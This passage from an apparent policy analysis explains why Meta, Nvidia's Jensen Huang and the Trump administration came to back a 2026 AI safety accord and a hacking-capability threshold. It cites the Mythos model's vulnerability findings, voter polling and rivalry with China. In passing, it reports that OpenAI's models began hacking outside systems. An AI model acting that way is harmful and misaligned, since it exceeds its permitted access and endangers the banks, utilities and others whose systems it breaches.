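Meta's stated reasons don't fully explain its change in position. Zuckerberg reportedly lobbied against the May order, and the company refused the European code in 2025, but it signed the accord, which is easier to follow than either. Jensen Huang, who has criticized talk of doom, sat beside Trump at the signing and said that "safety is how trust is earned". That is an argument about customers and voters, and someone can make it without taking a view on catastrophe.

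Events could have pushed all of them in this direction without changing anyone's estimate of extinction risk. The vulnerabilities Mythos found were a practical problem for banks and utilities, and the Treasury Secretary led much of the government's response. The Stimson Center wrote that Mythos had moved AI risk "from theory to reality for many". Basu described the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of safety failures so far. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

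Republican voters were another source of pressure. In a May 2026 Future of Life Institute poll described by Kahn, 79% of them wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block a model that threatened national security. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But in the same week, more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. They wanted much more than was in the draft that Sacks was about to stop.

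Rivalry with China is a weaker explanation, because people on both sides cited it. Trump cited it when he dropped the May order, and Sacks cited it as a reason to strengthen American computer systems quickly. It can explain why the review shrank to 30 days and why nothing in the order or the accord can stop a release, but not why an administration hostile to AI regulation adopted a capability threshold. Mythos is a better explanation for that, since the order limits its threshold to hacking, the one dangerous ability that a model had just demonstrated in public.
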